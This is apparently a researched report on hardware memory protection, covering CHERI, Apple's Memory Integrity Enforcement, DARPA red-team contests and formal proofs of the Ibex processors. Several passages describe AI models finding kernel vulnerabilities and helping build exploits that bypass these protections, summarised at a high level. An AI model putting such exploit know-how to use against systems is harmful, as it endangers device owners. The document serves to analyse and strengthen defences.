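A different sample gives similar results. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel*, classified 439 vulnerabilities in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels, many of them unrelated to memory safety, with at least two people examining each one. They found that CHERI would block 61% of the vulnerabilities if the kernel invalidated old pointers to freed memory, and 35% if it didn't. CheriBSD's kernel doesn't currently invalidate these pointers. Kernels allocate and free memory constantly (Linux does so for every network packet), and Li and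 colleagues aren't sure that a practical way to invalidate them is possible.

Even these figures may somewhat overstate CHERI's benefit. They include 60 cases in which the kernel follows an invalid pointer, most commonly one to address zero. This often crashes the kernel on an ordinary computer and also causes a fault on a CHERI computer, so the outcome may hardly change. Leaving out all 60 reduces the shares to 47% and 21%. But attackers can sometimes exploit such bugs, so these lower shares understate the benefit, and the real benefit probably lies in between.

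Better programming languages can prevent some of the vulnerabilities that CHERI misses. Li and colleagues estimated that rewriting the code in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, would have stopped 84% of the 234 Linux driver vulnerabilities in their sample, compared with 70% for CHERI with temporal safety and 38% for CHERI without it. Rust also prevents many mistakes in initialising memory and coordinating parallel tasks. However, Rust programs usually contain some code marked "unsafe", where a single error can expose all of memory. CHERI would still limit the damage from such errors, and it requires far less rewriting of code.

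The mix of bugs matters as much as the total. In Microsoft's 2019 figures, spatial errors made up 44% of memory defects and temporal errors 29%. In a survey of memory-safety vulnerabilities from 2015 to 2022, also cited in *Mon CHÉRI*, 18% were spatial and 49% temporal. Bounds checking alone would be much less effective against the second mix.

In *A new analysis of CVE vulnerabilites*, Shaw (2026) examined the public vulnerability database, which holds more than 314,000 records going back to 1999. Many records already name the type of flaw. Shaw used a language model to classify the rest, and it occasionally invented a category. Shaw concluded that memory-safety flaws are a growing threat and that CHERI needs better temporal safety. Joly and colleagues reached the same conclusion about temporal safety in 2020. Shaw works for Codasip, a processor design company with a commercial interest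 in CHERI, so the admission that CHERI's temporal safety is weak is more persuasive than the claim that the threat is growing.

Shaw also argues that counting single flaws understates the benefit, because modern attacks link several exploits together and blocking one can break the chain. Shaw's example is an attack on iPhones, analysed by the security company Kaspersky, that CHERI would have stopped at the first exploit. But an attacker who has another way to start can use that instead, and AI makes replacement exploits easier to find.

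### What AI tools are finding

The bugs AI models find in operating systems and browsers are largely the kind CHERI addresses. Anthropic described the early results of Claude Mythos Preview as "primarily memory safety vulnerabilities", according to Mhassni, who works for Intel. Some were temporal rather than spatial errors. Mhassni lists several use-after-free bugs in browser components from the same period, and one of Anthropic's attack chains against an operating system kernel relied on writing to memory the kernel had already freed.

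These results partly reflect where people pointed the models. Memory errors also suit automated search because a crash confirms the bug is real, while a missing permission check gives no such signal. AI models find other kinds of flaws too, such as the cloud settings error in AISI's platform.

A flaw found by AI has become a test case for protective hardware. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos Preview had found a vulnerability in the FreeBSD kernel, CVE-2026-4747, that let a remote attacker take complete control of a machine without logging in. The flaw was a classic stack buffer overflow in the kernel's RPCSEC_GSS code, which secures requests that one computer sends to another over a network. The security firm Calif used another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write a working exploit and published it.

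CheriBSD contains the same code. Davis (2026), in *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD*, reports that a researcher in Cambridge's CHERI group wrote a program to carry out the overflow, the first step of the public exploits. The CHERI processor trapped before the copy could corrupt any memory, then the kernel stopped and the machine rebooted. On CHERI, an attack that would have given an outsider control of the machine can only crash it, and Davis rates the severity High instead of Critical.

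The evidence has limits. The test came from CHERI's own developers, and Davis wrote about it for an alliance that promotes the technology. It covered only the first step of the published exploits, the overflow. Blocking the overflow defeats those exploits because their later steps depend on it, but nobody reported trying to find a way around the trap. The bug was also the kind that CHERI handles best. CheriBSD would have had no equivalent defence against a use-after-free bug in the same kernel.

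Intel also stopped the exploit, using hardware already on sale. Its engineers patched FreeBSD to use a shadow stack, a protected second copy of the addresses to which functions return. Mhassni reports that Calif's exploit worked on an Intel processor with the feature off and failed with it on. Unlike the CHERI researcher, Intel tested the whole exploit. But the shadow stack protects only return addresses, and it acts only after the overflow has overwritten memory. An attacker who could benefit from changing other data would not trigger it, whereas CHERI prevents the overflow itself.

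### What stays open

Li and colleagues' classification of kernel vulnerabilities gives a good idea of what remains when the hardware does its job.

| What the flaw leads to | Number | Would CHERI block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Access outside an object's bounds | 94 | Yes |
| Use of an invalid pointer | 60 | Yes |
| Use after free | 113 | Only if the kernel invalidates old pointers |
| Access that the rules should forbid | 36 | No |
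| Reading uninitialised memory | 31 | No |
| Other behaviour contrary to the specification | 28 | No |
| A processor that never becomes free | 24 | No |
| Memory or other resources never released | 24 | No |
| Freeing the same memory twice | 14 | No |
| Deliberate halt or other exception | 14 | No |
| Hijacked control flow | 1 | No |

Flaws in access rules are the largest group of vulnerabilities that CHERI can't stop. In one FreeBSD case, a missing check let a privileged process inside a jail (a restricted environment) change its root directory, the top of the file system it can see, to one outside the jail. In a Linux case, an ordinary user could end other people's connections to network storage. Both kernels used valid pointers throughout and ran their code as written, so a processor couldn't detect that a permission check was missing.

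Many logic errors likewise never involve an improper memory access, even when the result is harmful. Injection flaws, which let an attacker slip commands into data that a program passes on, belong in the same group. A security commentator quoted in SecurityBrief UK names injection and memory safety among the leading categories in a catalogue of 1,484 vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. The catalogue also includes missing login checks.

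Attackers can still cause denial of service in two ways. Some bugs make a machine hang or run out of memory without breaking any memory rule. In one FreeBSD bug, a length of zero in a network message sent the kernel into an endless loop. CHERI also turns some attempted takeovers into crashes, which an attacker can trigger again after each reboot. For a hospital or a power company, repeated outages could be nearly as bad as an intrusion. Davis suggests that compartments might one day confine a crash to the faulty component, but the CHERI team is still researching this.

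Misuse of legitimate access, such as logging in with a stolen password, doesn't appear in the table because it needs no kernel flaw. Narrow compartments can reduce what any one account or program can reach, but someone has to decide how narrow to make them.

Trusted software can also issue capabilities that are too broad. CheriBSD's kernel has a function that returns a capability covering all of the machine's physical memory, so a bug in code that uses it could access memory far beyond the intended object without causing a trap. The developers have added a version limited to a single page, a small fixed-size block of memory. When Li and colleagues counted, 107 of the 401 uses had switched to it.

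## How has protective hardware held up against skilled attackers and AI?

Sorting old vulnerabilities shows which bugs a processor should block, but not what happens when skilled attackers spend weeks looking for a way around the protection. Few organisations have paid for that kind of test. DARPA has done so twice, once for mathematically proved software and once for experimental processors. Apple's staff attacked its protective hardware for five years before release, but an outside firm then got past it in about five days with help from an AI model.

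### Proved software on ordinary chips

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ended in 2017, tested software and assumed that the hardware was correct. But it is one of the few cases in which professional attackers took on a system whose security relied on proof.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes DARPA tests in which a Red Team of professional penetration testers attacked vehicles without physical access but with full knowledge of them, including the source code. DARPA focused on remote attacks because an attacker can repeat them against many machines at once. The Red Team first spent six weeks on the unmodified vehicles and found serious flaws in all of them. In one demonstration it took over a small quadcopter in flight.

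The defenders then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines of it. They proved that the new code was memory-safe and that it ignored any message without valid credentials. The Red Team had another six weeks with the full source code and could not break in.

In the next, harder round, the defenders added an unproved Linux system to run a camera, as a real manufacturer might. The flight-critical code ran beside it on seL4, a small operating system core whose designers had proved that it keeps programs apart. DARPA then gave the Red Team full administrator rights inside the Linux part. After six weeks, the attackers could wreck the camera software, but they could not get out of the Linux part or disturb the flight. Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry pilots, passed the same test. In a later demonstration, neither a disloyal mechanic nor a camera with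 preinstalled malware could make it leave its permitted zone.

DARPA says the Red Team also tried and failed to hack the Little Bird in flight with two test pilots aboard, and that nobody has hacked the system since. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that DARPA also invited anyone at the DEF CON hacking convention to try hacking the quadcopter, and nobody succeeded. The DEF CON result adds little without knowing how many people tried or for how long.

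*The Fracture Project* (2017), the Red Team's final report from Draper Laboratory, credits the defenders with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but adds that vulnerabilities remained at the end. Some came from specifications that didn't capture what the designers wanted. One aircraft broke out of its permitted zone, and the Red Team could make a ground vehicle hit obstacles because the designers had modelled its braking badly. The programme had ruled much of communications security out of scope, so weaknesses remained there too. Some users also believed the proof tools guaranteed more than they did.

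DARPA's claim that nobody has hacked the system is therefore hard to accept unless it refers only to the properties the proofs covered. The result is impressive within those limits, because the attackers had the source code, six weeks and a foothold inside the system.

### Hundreds of hackers against experimental processors

In 2017 DARPA started a programme called SSITH to design processors that block common kinds of software attack. From July to October 2020 it offered cash to anyone who could break them, in a contest named Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT). DARPA (2020) announced designs from four teams:

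- The University of Cambridge and SRI International entered CHERI, protecting a mock voter database.
- The University of Michigan entered Morpheus, which encrypts pointers and reshuffles key details 20 times a second, so that whatever an attacker learns is out of date within 50 milliseconds.
- Lockheed Martin added circuits that run alongside the main processor and watch its instructions for signs of an attack.
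- The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) entered Sanctum, which runs sensitive programs in enclaves, areas of memory that even the operating system cannot read.

The designs ran on reconfigurable chips in Amazon's cloud, not on finished silicon. DARPA loaded them with software containing flaws that attackers could exploit on an ordinary processor. Participants could also write their own vulnerable program and try to exploit it despite the protection. That rule favoured the attackers, because in real life they have to rely on bugs that programmers leave behind.

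DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021) reports that more than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on more than 980 emulated processors. They found 10 valid vulnerabilities, seven rated critical and three high. Most of the reports relied on programs the participants had written, so the flaws DARPA planted were mostly useless to them. The teams fixed four of the vulnerabilities during the contest by this count, though DARPA's summary page lists three.

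The test was less severe than the totals suggest, averaging about 22 hours per person. According to Synack's *How I hacked my way to the top of DARPA’s hardware bug bounty*, Malcolm Stagg found six of the ten vulnerabilities over a few months. Synack, the security company that ran the contest, had taken him on only that August. A few more participants as persistent as Stagg might have found many more vulnerabilities.

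DARPA traced most of the critical flaws to interactions between the hardware, the firmware and the operating system. IEEE Spectrum's *Darpa Hacks Its Secure Hardware, Fends Off Most Attacks* gives the example of a hacker who stole a password manager from an enclave by attacking the firmware that guarded it. Stagg's four successful attacks on Sanctum also involved that firmware.

Stagg bypassed CHERI's protection twice, after studying the processor definition and the compiler without much success. Both bypasses exploited flaws in the software that hands out and checks capabilities. The memory allocator sometimes left old capabilities in memory it gave to a program, and an operating system function failed to check the limits on a pointer it received. MIT and the CHERI team responded quickly and in many cases sent Stagg their patches to test.

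Similar mistakes remained more than five years later. Guzairov and colleagues assumed that a program had loaded a malicious library, as could happen after a supply chain attack, and that CHERI compartments were supposed to contain it. They found four ways for the library to escape on CheriBSD and Morello Linux. In their final demonstration, the library obtained a private encryption key from the main program. The processor enforced every capability correctly, but the surrounding software had given the library capabilities it should not have had, or had left them where the library could find them. The researchers say that others had anticipated both weaknesses, but that nobody had shown such attacks were practical.

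The HACMS attackers had more control over their part of the system than this library did, yet they could not escape it. The system ran on an ordinary chip, but the HACMS team had formally verified the software that separated its parts. CheriBSD and Morello Linux had better hardware but no comparable proof for the code that distributes capabilities. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they are general-purpose systems and much harder to prove anything about than a helicopter's mission computer. But it does suggest that buying CHERI chips without checking the software that manages them would miss much of the benefit.

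### Apple's version of memory tagging

CHERI is still rare outside laboratories, but memory tagging is already in phones and laptops. The memory allocator labels each block of memory with a small number, the tag, and puts the same number in the pointer to that block. The hardware compares the two at every access and blocks the access if they differ. Suppose three neighbouring blocks have the tags 3, 9 and 5. A pointer to the middle block carries a 9, so the hardware stops the program if it uses that pointer to run past the end of the block into memory tagged 5. When the program frees the middle block, the allocator changes its tag, and any old pointer that still carries a 9 stops working.

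Arm's four-bit tags allow only 16 values. The allocator gives neighbouring blocks different tags, so a simple overrun into the next block always fails. An attacker who can aim at more distant memory has roughly a 1 in 16 chance of hitting a matching tag. If the tags change between attempts, the chance of at least one success in 11 attempts is 1 − (15/16)<sup>11</sup>, or just over half. But each wrong guess crashes the program, or the whole machine if the target is the kernel, and leaves a record. A careful attacker would rather find out the tag first or use a bug the tags don't catch.

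Arm published its Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) in 2019 as a way to find bugs. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* explains why the company thought MTE was too weak to stop attacks. It could report an error late, which gave an attacker time to act, and it didn't check access to untagged memory. Other researchers later showed that MTE in Google's Pixel phones leaked its tags through a side channel, which let them bypass the protection in Chrome and the Linux kernel. Apple worked with Arm on an improved specification, published in 2022.

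Apple built Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) on that specification and announced it in September 2025 with the iPhone 17. MIE checks tags immediately, separates different types of data in memory, and includes several measures to keep the tags secret. On the iPhone, it protects the kernel and more than 70 system processes. Apple later brought it to Macs with the M5 chip.

Apple's own attack team tested the MIE design from 2020 to 2025 by trying to rebuild real exploit chains that others had used against iPhones, and by trying newer bugs that looked most likely to survive. Apple reports that the team could not get any of the old chains working again, even by swapping in new bugs. Its stated aim was to make spyware far more expensive to develop. It admitted that some bugs survive, such as an overflow that stays inside a single block, but called these "extremely rare".

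Apple's test was long and apparently serious, but Apple chose the attackers, the bugs and what to publish. Outsiders cannot read the design, and Apple offered no proof for them to check.

### Five days in spring

In May 2026 Calif announced the first public exploit of a Mac kernel protected by MIE. It lets someone with an ordinary user account on an M5 Mac take complete control of the machine. The team found the bugs on 25 April and had a working exploit by 1 May, which they reported to Apple.

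Calif used Claude Mythos Preview to help identify the bugs and to assist throughout the work. Calif says the model found the bugs quickly because they belonged to well-known classes. Bypassing MIE without human help was harder for the model, and the team relied on its own expertise for that part.

An attacker must already be running a program on the Mac to use this exploit, so it would not let anyone in from the internet on its own. Calif also demonstrated it on a Mac, while Apple's claims were mainly about the iPhone and spyware. A complete spyware chain needs several more steps, so it is misleading to compare Calif's five days with the millions of dollars that Apple says such chains cost.

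Five days is probably also an underestimate of the effort. Calif had already been studying how AI could help build exploits that work despite memory tagging, and it found the Mac route by accident. The title of its Black Hat conference talk mentions "building on the ashes of 100 vulnerabilities", which hints at a lot of failed earlier work. We also don't know how long the same people would have needed on an older Mac without MIE, so we can't say how much harder the hardware made the attack. Even so, Apple had spent half a decade on this defence, and three people with a good model beat it within about eight months of its launch.

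In macOS 26.5, Apple patched a bug that Calif had discovered, but ironPeak, a security blog, points out that this bug was not part of the MIE exploit. Apple fixed the exploit's two bugs in macOS 26.6, which was available by 27 July, almost three months after the exploit first worked. Until then, M5 Macs were exposed to anyone else who had found the same two bugs.

On that day, Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge* described the two bugs and invited people and AI systems to build their own exploit before Calif presented its own on 5 August. Security researcher Matt Suiche assigned the task to an AI agent running on Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Suiche (2026), in *Calif MIE, Part I*, reports 43 hours of active work over five days and about 8.8 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. The agent gained a limited ability to change kernel memory but never took control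 of the machine. Suiche left the technical choices to the agent, though he told it when he thought it had reached a dead end.

The agent had less to do than Calif because it started with a published description of both bugs. But it worked mainly in a virtual machine rather than directly on an M5 Mac. The account of its performance, which the agent wrote itself, attributes its failure to the virtual machine. The result fits Calif's view that expert humans made the difference, but can't confirm it because the model and environment were different.

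There is little reason to expect that human role to last. Calif described what a model could do in April, and GPT-6 Astra has since found exploitable flaws in browsers and operating systems without human help. However, no model of that strength seems to have publicly attempted Calif's challenge.

### Would capabilities have done better?

MIE is a closed design that makes exploitation harder but is not guaranteed to prevent it. Calif's success is evidence about this kind of protection and not direct evidence about open designs or formal proof, though some of the lesson still applies to CHERI.

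Protective hardware reduces the number of bugs attackers can use, but AI helps them find more bugs. Suppose one bug in a hundred remains exploitable under a given protection. An attacker who finds 10 bugs has about a 10% chance of finding at least one that still works, while an attacker who finds 300 has a 95% chance. The number of bugs being found is growing fast. In September 2026 Apple patched 273 vulnerabilities in one round of updates, which Zero Day Initiative's *The Apple Security Update Review for September 2026* (2026) links to AI-assisted discovery. CHERI leaves some bugs exploitable, so finding more bugs helps attackers against it too.

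MIE and CHERI still depend on software. MIE needs well-designed allocators and an operating system that keeps MIE's tags secret. CHERI needs allocators and kernels that hand out the right capabilities, and the bypasses by Stagg and by Guzairov and colleagues show how easily they can get this wrong.

Unlike memory tagging, CHERI does not rely on a secret, so it needs no equivalent of Apple's work to hide tags. It would probably have blocked only one of the two bugs that Calif used. One leaked memory that the kernel had not cleared, and CHERI does not stop a program from reading leftover data. The other made the kernel treat an ordinary number as a pointer, which should fail in a kernel that uses capabilities throughout, because the number has no validity tag. Losing one bug would have broken this exploit, though the attackers could have looked for a replacement. This is a prediction from the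 descriptions of the bugs, since nobody seems to have tried the exploit on a CHERI machine.

There also appears to be no public account of an AI system attacking a CHERI machine. The closest case is the FreeBSD flaw described earlier. Davis reported that a human researcher triggered the bug, which an AI model had found, and the processor stopped it. That tested one known bug, whereas the FETT participants could look for weaknesses anywhere in the system. A comparable test with AI would give a strong model the CheriBSD source code, a machine to experiment on and several weeks. Stagg found the two CHERI bypasses by studying public source code and writing test programs, both of which current models do well.

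## How far has mathematical proof of chip designs got?

Both CHERI bypasses in the FETT contest exploited flaws in the software around the processor. A flaw in the processor would have been worse, because an owner can update the software on a finished chip but can't change its circuits. An AI model can also search a published design for flaws for much longer than any contestant. Designers therefore have good reason to find mistakes before manufacturing, and most still rely mainly on testing to do so.

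### How engineers check a chip today

Chip engineers call all such checking "verification", even when it involves no proof. Most of it is simulation. A program computes what the RTL would do at each clock tick, and the engineers compare the results with those of a reference model. For a processor, they often generate long streams of random instructions. Engineers can't try every input, so they track coverage, which measures how much of the design the tests have exercised. Code coverage is the share of the RTL that the tests have activated. For functional coverage, the engineers list situations in advance, such as an interrupt arriving in the middle of a memory access, and measure the share that the tests have reached.

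OpenTitan is unusual because its developers publish these figures. The 90% that Google reports applies to both kinds of coverage, for the separate blocks and for the complete design. *Verification Stages*, the checklist for OpenTitan's Ibex processor core, shows how much judgement goes into a figure like 90%. Some items on the functional list combine many conditions and contain a huge number of situations. To keep them from dominating, the team averages the percentages for each item. If the tests reach all 10 situations in one item and 800 of the 1,000 in another, the average is 90%, although they have reached only 810 of the 1,010 situations, or 80%. The method is defensible, but readers could easily overestimate how much has been tested.

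Ibex's memory protection has very many combinations to test. The team calls random testing "very inefficient" at exploring them, needs many runs to reach its target, and counts the coverage from runs that time out. Another test, which mixes traps, interrupts and debugging, fails on many of its random inputs. The team assigns that test to the next stage of OpenTitan's process, which requires 100% coverage. The checklist marks everything in that stage as not started.

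Engineers also use proof, but usually on small pieces of a design. OpenTitan's developers use it for some security features, including one that detects glitches in the processor's registers. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* summarises an older industry survey in which teams had used formal property checking on 35% of chip designs and automatic formal checks, which look for standard mistakes, on 32%. A typical property might be that two units never use the same set of wires at once. Proving that a complete processor obeys its ISA is a much bigger job.

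Commercial teams rarely publish as much as OpenTitan, but a survey gives some idea of how they fare. Siemens, which sells verification software, runs it with the Wilson Research Group. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) covers 604 people, of whom 320 work on custom chips and 284 on FPGAs, which customers can reconfigure after manufacture. Only 5% of the custom chip group reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version was good enough to go into production. The group also reported spending an average of 49% of project time on verification.

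The first-silicon success rate was 14.4% in 2024, according to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). For years before that it had stayed between 30% and 33%, according to Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*. The long decline is probably less steep than it looks, because the organisers began recruiting participants differently in 2024. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* advises against comparing exact values across that change. The 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same method, but the 2026 group had a larger share of people working on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to design. Harry Foster, who leads the study at Siemens, warns that the study doesn't establish a cause. Problems with firmware, power, timing or logic can all force a redesign.

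Even so, these teams spend about half their time on verification, and nearly all of them have to manufacture the chip again. The extra manufacturing rounds remove faults that stop a chip from working. A security flaw may have no effect until someone attacks it, so a chip can pass every round with the flaw in place. Among the FPGA participants, 98% said at least one significant bug had escaped into production.

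### Proving something about a counter

Proofs about circuits usually rely on a program called a model checker. An engineer writes down a property that should always hold, and the model checker either proves it or produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps that violates the property.

A three-bit counter can hold any whole number from 0 to 7. If it starts at 0 and adds 2 at every tick of the clock, wrapping round to 0 after 6, we can prove that it never equals 7 by listing the values it takes, which are 0, 2, 4 and 6. Listing doesn't work for a processor, because the 31 general registers of a standard 32-bit RISC-V core alone hold 992 bits, which allows 2<sup>992</sup> combinations.

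Induction avoids the list. The model checker tries to prove that the property holds at the start, and that whenever it holds at one tick it also holds at the next. The first part is true for the counter because it starts at 0, not 7. The second part fails because a counter at 5 satisfies the property and moves to 7 at the next tick. The real counter never reaches 5, but the induction step considers every value that satisfies the property, including values the counter can't reach, so the checker reports a false alarm.

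An engineer can fix this with a lemma, a helper fact that the checker proves first. Here the lemma is that the counter is always even. The counter starts at 0, and adding 2 to an even number gives another even number (6 wraps round to 0). So induction proves the lemma, and since 7 is odd, the counter can never equal 7.

The other remedy is k-step induction, in which the checker assumes that the property held for k ticks in a row and tries to prove it for the next one. It also has to check the first k ticks directly.

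| Ticks assumed | Sequence that defeats the proof |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5, then 7 |
| 2 | 3, 5, then 7 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 5, then 7 |
| 4 | None |

Four ticks are enough because the odd values cycle through 1, 3, 5 and 7, so any four odd values in a row include 7. Four values in a row without a 7 must therefore be even, and so must the next value. The first four values, 0, 2, 4 and 6, do not include 7 either, which completes the proof.

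If the counter also had a pause button, it could stay at 5 for any number of ticks before moving to 7, so k-step induction would fail however large k is. The lemma about even numbers would still work, because pausing doesn't change the value.

Processors pause constantly, mostly to wait for memory, and *COSMIC verification* (Ploix and van der Maas, 2026) describes the same difficulty in a real processor. Ploix and van der Maas wanted to prove that an instruction's result is correct whenever the instruction commits. An instruction commits when its result becomes final. The checker could start from an unreachable state in which a wrong result was already waiting, and any number of ticks could pass before the instruction committed. They needed the stronger lemma that every result is correct from the moment it exists. Engineers find such lemmas by running the proof, studying the false alarm,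 writing a lemma that rules it out and trying again. Ploix and colleagues did nearly all of this by hand for Ibex and CHERIoT-Ibex.

### What the Ibex proofs establish

A proof of correctness needs an exact definition of "correct". The written RISC-V specification is 958 pages long, compared with 5,252 for Intel's and 11,952 for Arm's, according to Ploix's *Formal Verification for Processor Cores*. A model checker can't use a prose specification, but RISC-V also has one in Sail, a programming language for describing what instructions do. RISC-V International, which maintains the standard, adopted the Sail version as its official reference model in 2020.

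Translating Sail into a form that a model checker accepts used to be slow. In 2021 Gao and Melham carried out the first extensive proof of a CHERI processor, CHERI-Flute, and translated the relevant parts of the specification by hand, which took more than 1,000 lines of code. An instruction can fail in over a dozen ways, and describing the right outcome of each would have taken too long, so they covered only instructions that succeed. Their proof therefore shows that the processor never completes a CHERI instruction that it should refuse, but not that it ends up in the right state after refusing one. They also left out the ordinary RISC-V instructions, but still found several bugs.

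Ploix and colleagues wrote a compiler that automatically translates the Sail specification into a block of SystemVerilog, the language Ibex is written in. The block takes the contents of the registers, one instruction and any data arriving from memory, and works out the registers' new contents and any request to memory. The model checker can then compare the specification with the processor directly, including what happens when an instruction fails.

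They proved that if the processor and the specification start in the same state and receive the same inputs, both make the same memory requests in the same order forever. A request includes the address and, for a write, the data. The team chose memory traffic because it is visible from outside the core, so a reader can understand the claim without knowing what the internal signals mean. The argument has four parts:

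1. Each instruction changes the registers as the specification requires.
2. Nothing changes between instructions, so each one starts from the state in which the specification left the previous one.
3. The memory requests made along the way match those in the specification.
4. The processor always reaches the next point of comparison.

The last part is called liveness. Without it, the processor could deviate from the specification during a period when the proof never compares the two. A processor that stopped would also pass the other three parts, since it would never make a wrong request.

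The processor works on up to three instructions at once, each at a different stage, so there is no single moment at which to compare it with the specification. The team put the specification inside the pipeline. When an instruction leaves the execute stage, the model computes what the specification requires and carries the answer with the instruction, checking each change as the hardware makes it. This check could miss bugs in how one instruction hands over to the next, so the second part of the argument covers them.

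Ploix and colleagues joined the four parts with a written mathematical argument. Ploix, who began the proof as an Oxford undergraduate in summer 2023, later checked that step in Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

### The bugs they found

Rebuilding a capability's shortened bounds takes several comparisons, and CHERIoT-Ibex saves time by keeping their results next to the capability. One especially productive lemma was that these saved results always agree with the capability's address. The team proved it separately for each block of the processor, and the whole proof takes about two minutes. When the proof failed, the processor was usually mishandling a capability somewhere.

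The most serious of the roughly 30 bugs in CHERIoT-Ibex broke the rule that a program's rights can only shrink. One was in the check that every load and store must pass. The processor subtracted the width of the access from the capability's top bound and compared the address with the result. For a four-byte access with a top bound of 0, the result should have been −4, but 32-bit arithmetic turns that into 4,294,967,292. Nearly every address is below that number, so the processor could allow access to memory far outside the capability. The designers and the proof team needed several attempts to fix it.

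Another bug affected how the processor removes permissions from a capability. CHERIoT can encode only the useful combinations of permissions, so if removing one leaves a combination that it can't encode, the processor must remove more until it reaches one that it can. Because of a small error in the RTL, a capability could end up with more permissions than it had before.

A third bug occurred only when a program jumped outside its permitted code and an interrupt arrived before memory had returned the next instruction. The processor then saved a return capability whose bounds had changed. The designers had left out a check because they believed an earlier stage made it unnecessary. Random tests rarely produce this combination, but the model checker covers every possible moment for the interrupt.

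The small core with thirty bugs was a young design when the proof began, and Ploix and colleagues have no doubt that intensive simulation would have found some of them. Plain Ibex is a better guide to what a proof adds after years of testing. They found two bugs in it, one practically harmless. The other was in memory protection, where the Ibex team had found random testing inefficient. If a program changed the protection settings with one particular kind of instruction, the processor still checked the next instruction against the old settings.

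Proof found few bugs in a mature design and many in new security circuits, which is a good reason to prove new protective hardware correct before anyone relies on it. Ploix notes that the CHERI certification of CHERIoT-Ibex, announced in March 2026, cited this work as central.

### A proof that anyone can rerun

The original proof ran only on a commercial model checker, so an outsider needed an expensive licence to repeat it. In January 2026 lowRISC, the non-profit company that maintains Ibex, announced that it had reproduced the proof for plain Ibex using only free software. lowRISC's *Open Source Correctness Proof for Ibex* explains how. The program Slang reads the RTL and the compiled specification, and Yosys reduces them to a compact description of logic gates, together with about 900 properties. The model checker rIC3 then proves the properties in stages. Each stage can use what earlier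 stages proved, just as the proof about 7 used the fact that the counter is even. Most of the properties need only one- or two-step induction.

The whole proof runs in less than 45 minutes on a good machine. lowRISC has made it part of the automatic checks on Ibex, so it applies to the current source, which matters because people keep changing an open design. Anyone who modifies Ibex can rerun the proof, although a large change would probably require new lemmas.

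rIC3 can also produce a certificate for each property that a separate program can check, so a sceptic needn't trust the model checker. The free tools are much worse than commercial ones at helping an engineer understand a counterexample, and lowRISC still recommends a commercial tool for that.

lowRISC lists three main caveats, which it considers relatively minor: instruction fetch, behaviour that the specification leaves open, and the exact configuration of Ibex used in the proof. Fetch is separate because the Sail specification has no equivalent of the buffer in which Ibex holds instructions before running them. Ploix and colleagues proved instead that an instruction leaves the buffer with the same address it had on entering.

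lowRISC also says that the result implicitly proves "any security property of RISC-V itself" for Ibex. This is reasonable for properties that depend on what instructions do, such as which memory a program can reach. It doesn't hold for secrets that leak through timing, because the specification doesn't mention timing.

### Larger processors

Ibex and CHERIoT-Ibex are among the simplest commercial processors, with three pipeline stages, no branch predictor and no virtual memory. The processors in laptops and servers are far larger, and proofs about them usually cover either the architecture or only part of the hardware's behaviour.

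The proof for Arm's Morello is the most ambitious about an architecture. It shows that software can't gain any capability beyond those it could already reach at the start, until it passes control to another part of the system through one of the approved routes. According to Light Blue Touchpaper, Arm's specification of Morello ran to 62,000 lines, which became 210,000 when translated for Isabelle, a program for writing and checking proofs. This was close to the limit of what such programs can handle. The researchers kept the task manageable by proving, for each instruction, that every capability it writes to a register comes legally from the ones it was given, and that a suitable capability authorises every memory access. If both facts hold for every instruction, they hold for every program.

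The main proof took two people about 24 person-months. Preparing the models and tools took another 23, and generating and running tests took 17. The team worked from weekly copies of the specification while Arm was still writing it, and found three errors that would have broken the property. Arm fixed them before manufacturing the chip. An error in the specification is particularly serious because every chip that follows it correctly will contain the error.

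The researchers said that proving the Morello chip itself follows the specification was "beyond the current state of the art". Morello's processor is adapted from the Neoverse N1, a fast Arm design for servers.

CHERI-CVA6 lies between Ibex and Morello. CVA6 is an open RISC-V core large enough to run a full operating system, and Ploix has been working with lowRISC since late 2025 to prove a version with CHERI. An instruction that finishes early waits in a table until the ones before it have committed, so several results may be pending at once. The team compares each waiting result with the output of a copy of the processor's own execution circuits, because comparing them all with the specification would be too slow. It needs the specification only when an instruction commits.

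By March 2026 Ploix and van der Maas had proved that ordinary arithmetic instructions, instructions that manipulate capabilities, and jumps that cause no exception write the correct results to registers. They still had to cover memory access, exceptions, control registers and the program counter, which tracks the next instruction to run. The existing proofs also assume that the registers and the instruction were correct to begin with, which the finished proof will have to establish. The team had found five bugs, two of them in an instruction that sets a capability's bounds. The team has not yet published the proof code, so outsiders can't check its progress.

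Arm has applied formal proof to more complex processors, but its proofs are less complete. In 2016 it described ISA-Formal, a method it had used on eight of its processors. The method works on anything from three-stage microcontrollers to out-of-order cores, which run instructions in whatever order is fastest. It found bugs that would have been hard to catch in simulation. But the proofs are bounded, meaning they check only a limited number of steps, so they can miss bugs that take more steps to appear. They also leave out exceptions and the memory management unit, which controls which memory each program can use.

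Full proofs of fast processors are hard. An out-of-order core may have more than a hundred instructions in progress, and the proof needs lemmas about every place where a result can wait or take a shortcut. Those lemmas depend on the details of one design, so Ploix and colleagues doubt that theirs could be used directly on another. Memory traffic is also harder to compare. CHERIoT-Ibex makes memory requests in a predictable order, whereas a single instruction on some Arm processors can make up to 16 in no particular order. Cores that share memory can also affect one another, and the Morello proof considers only one core at a time.

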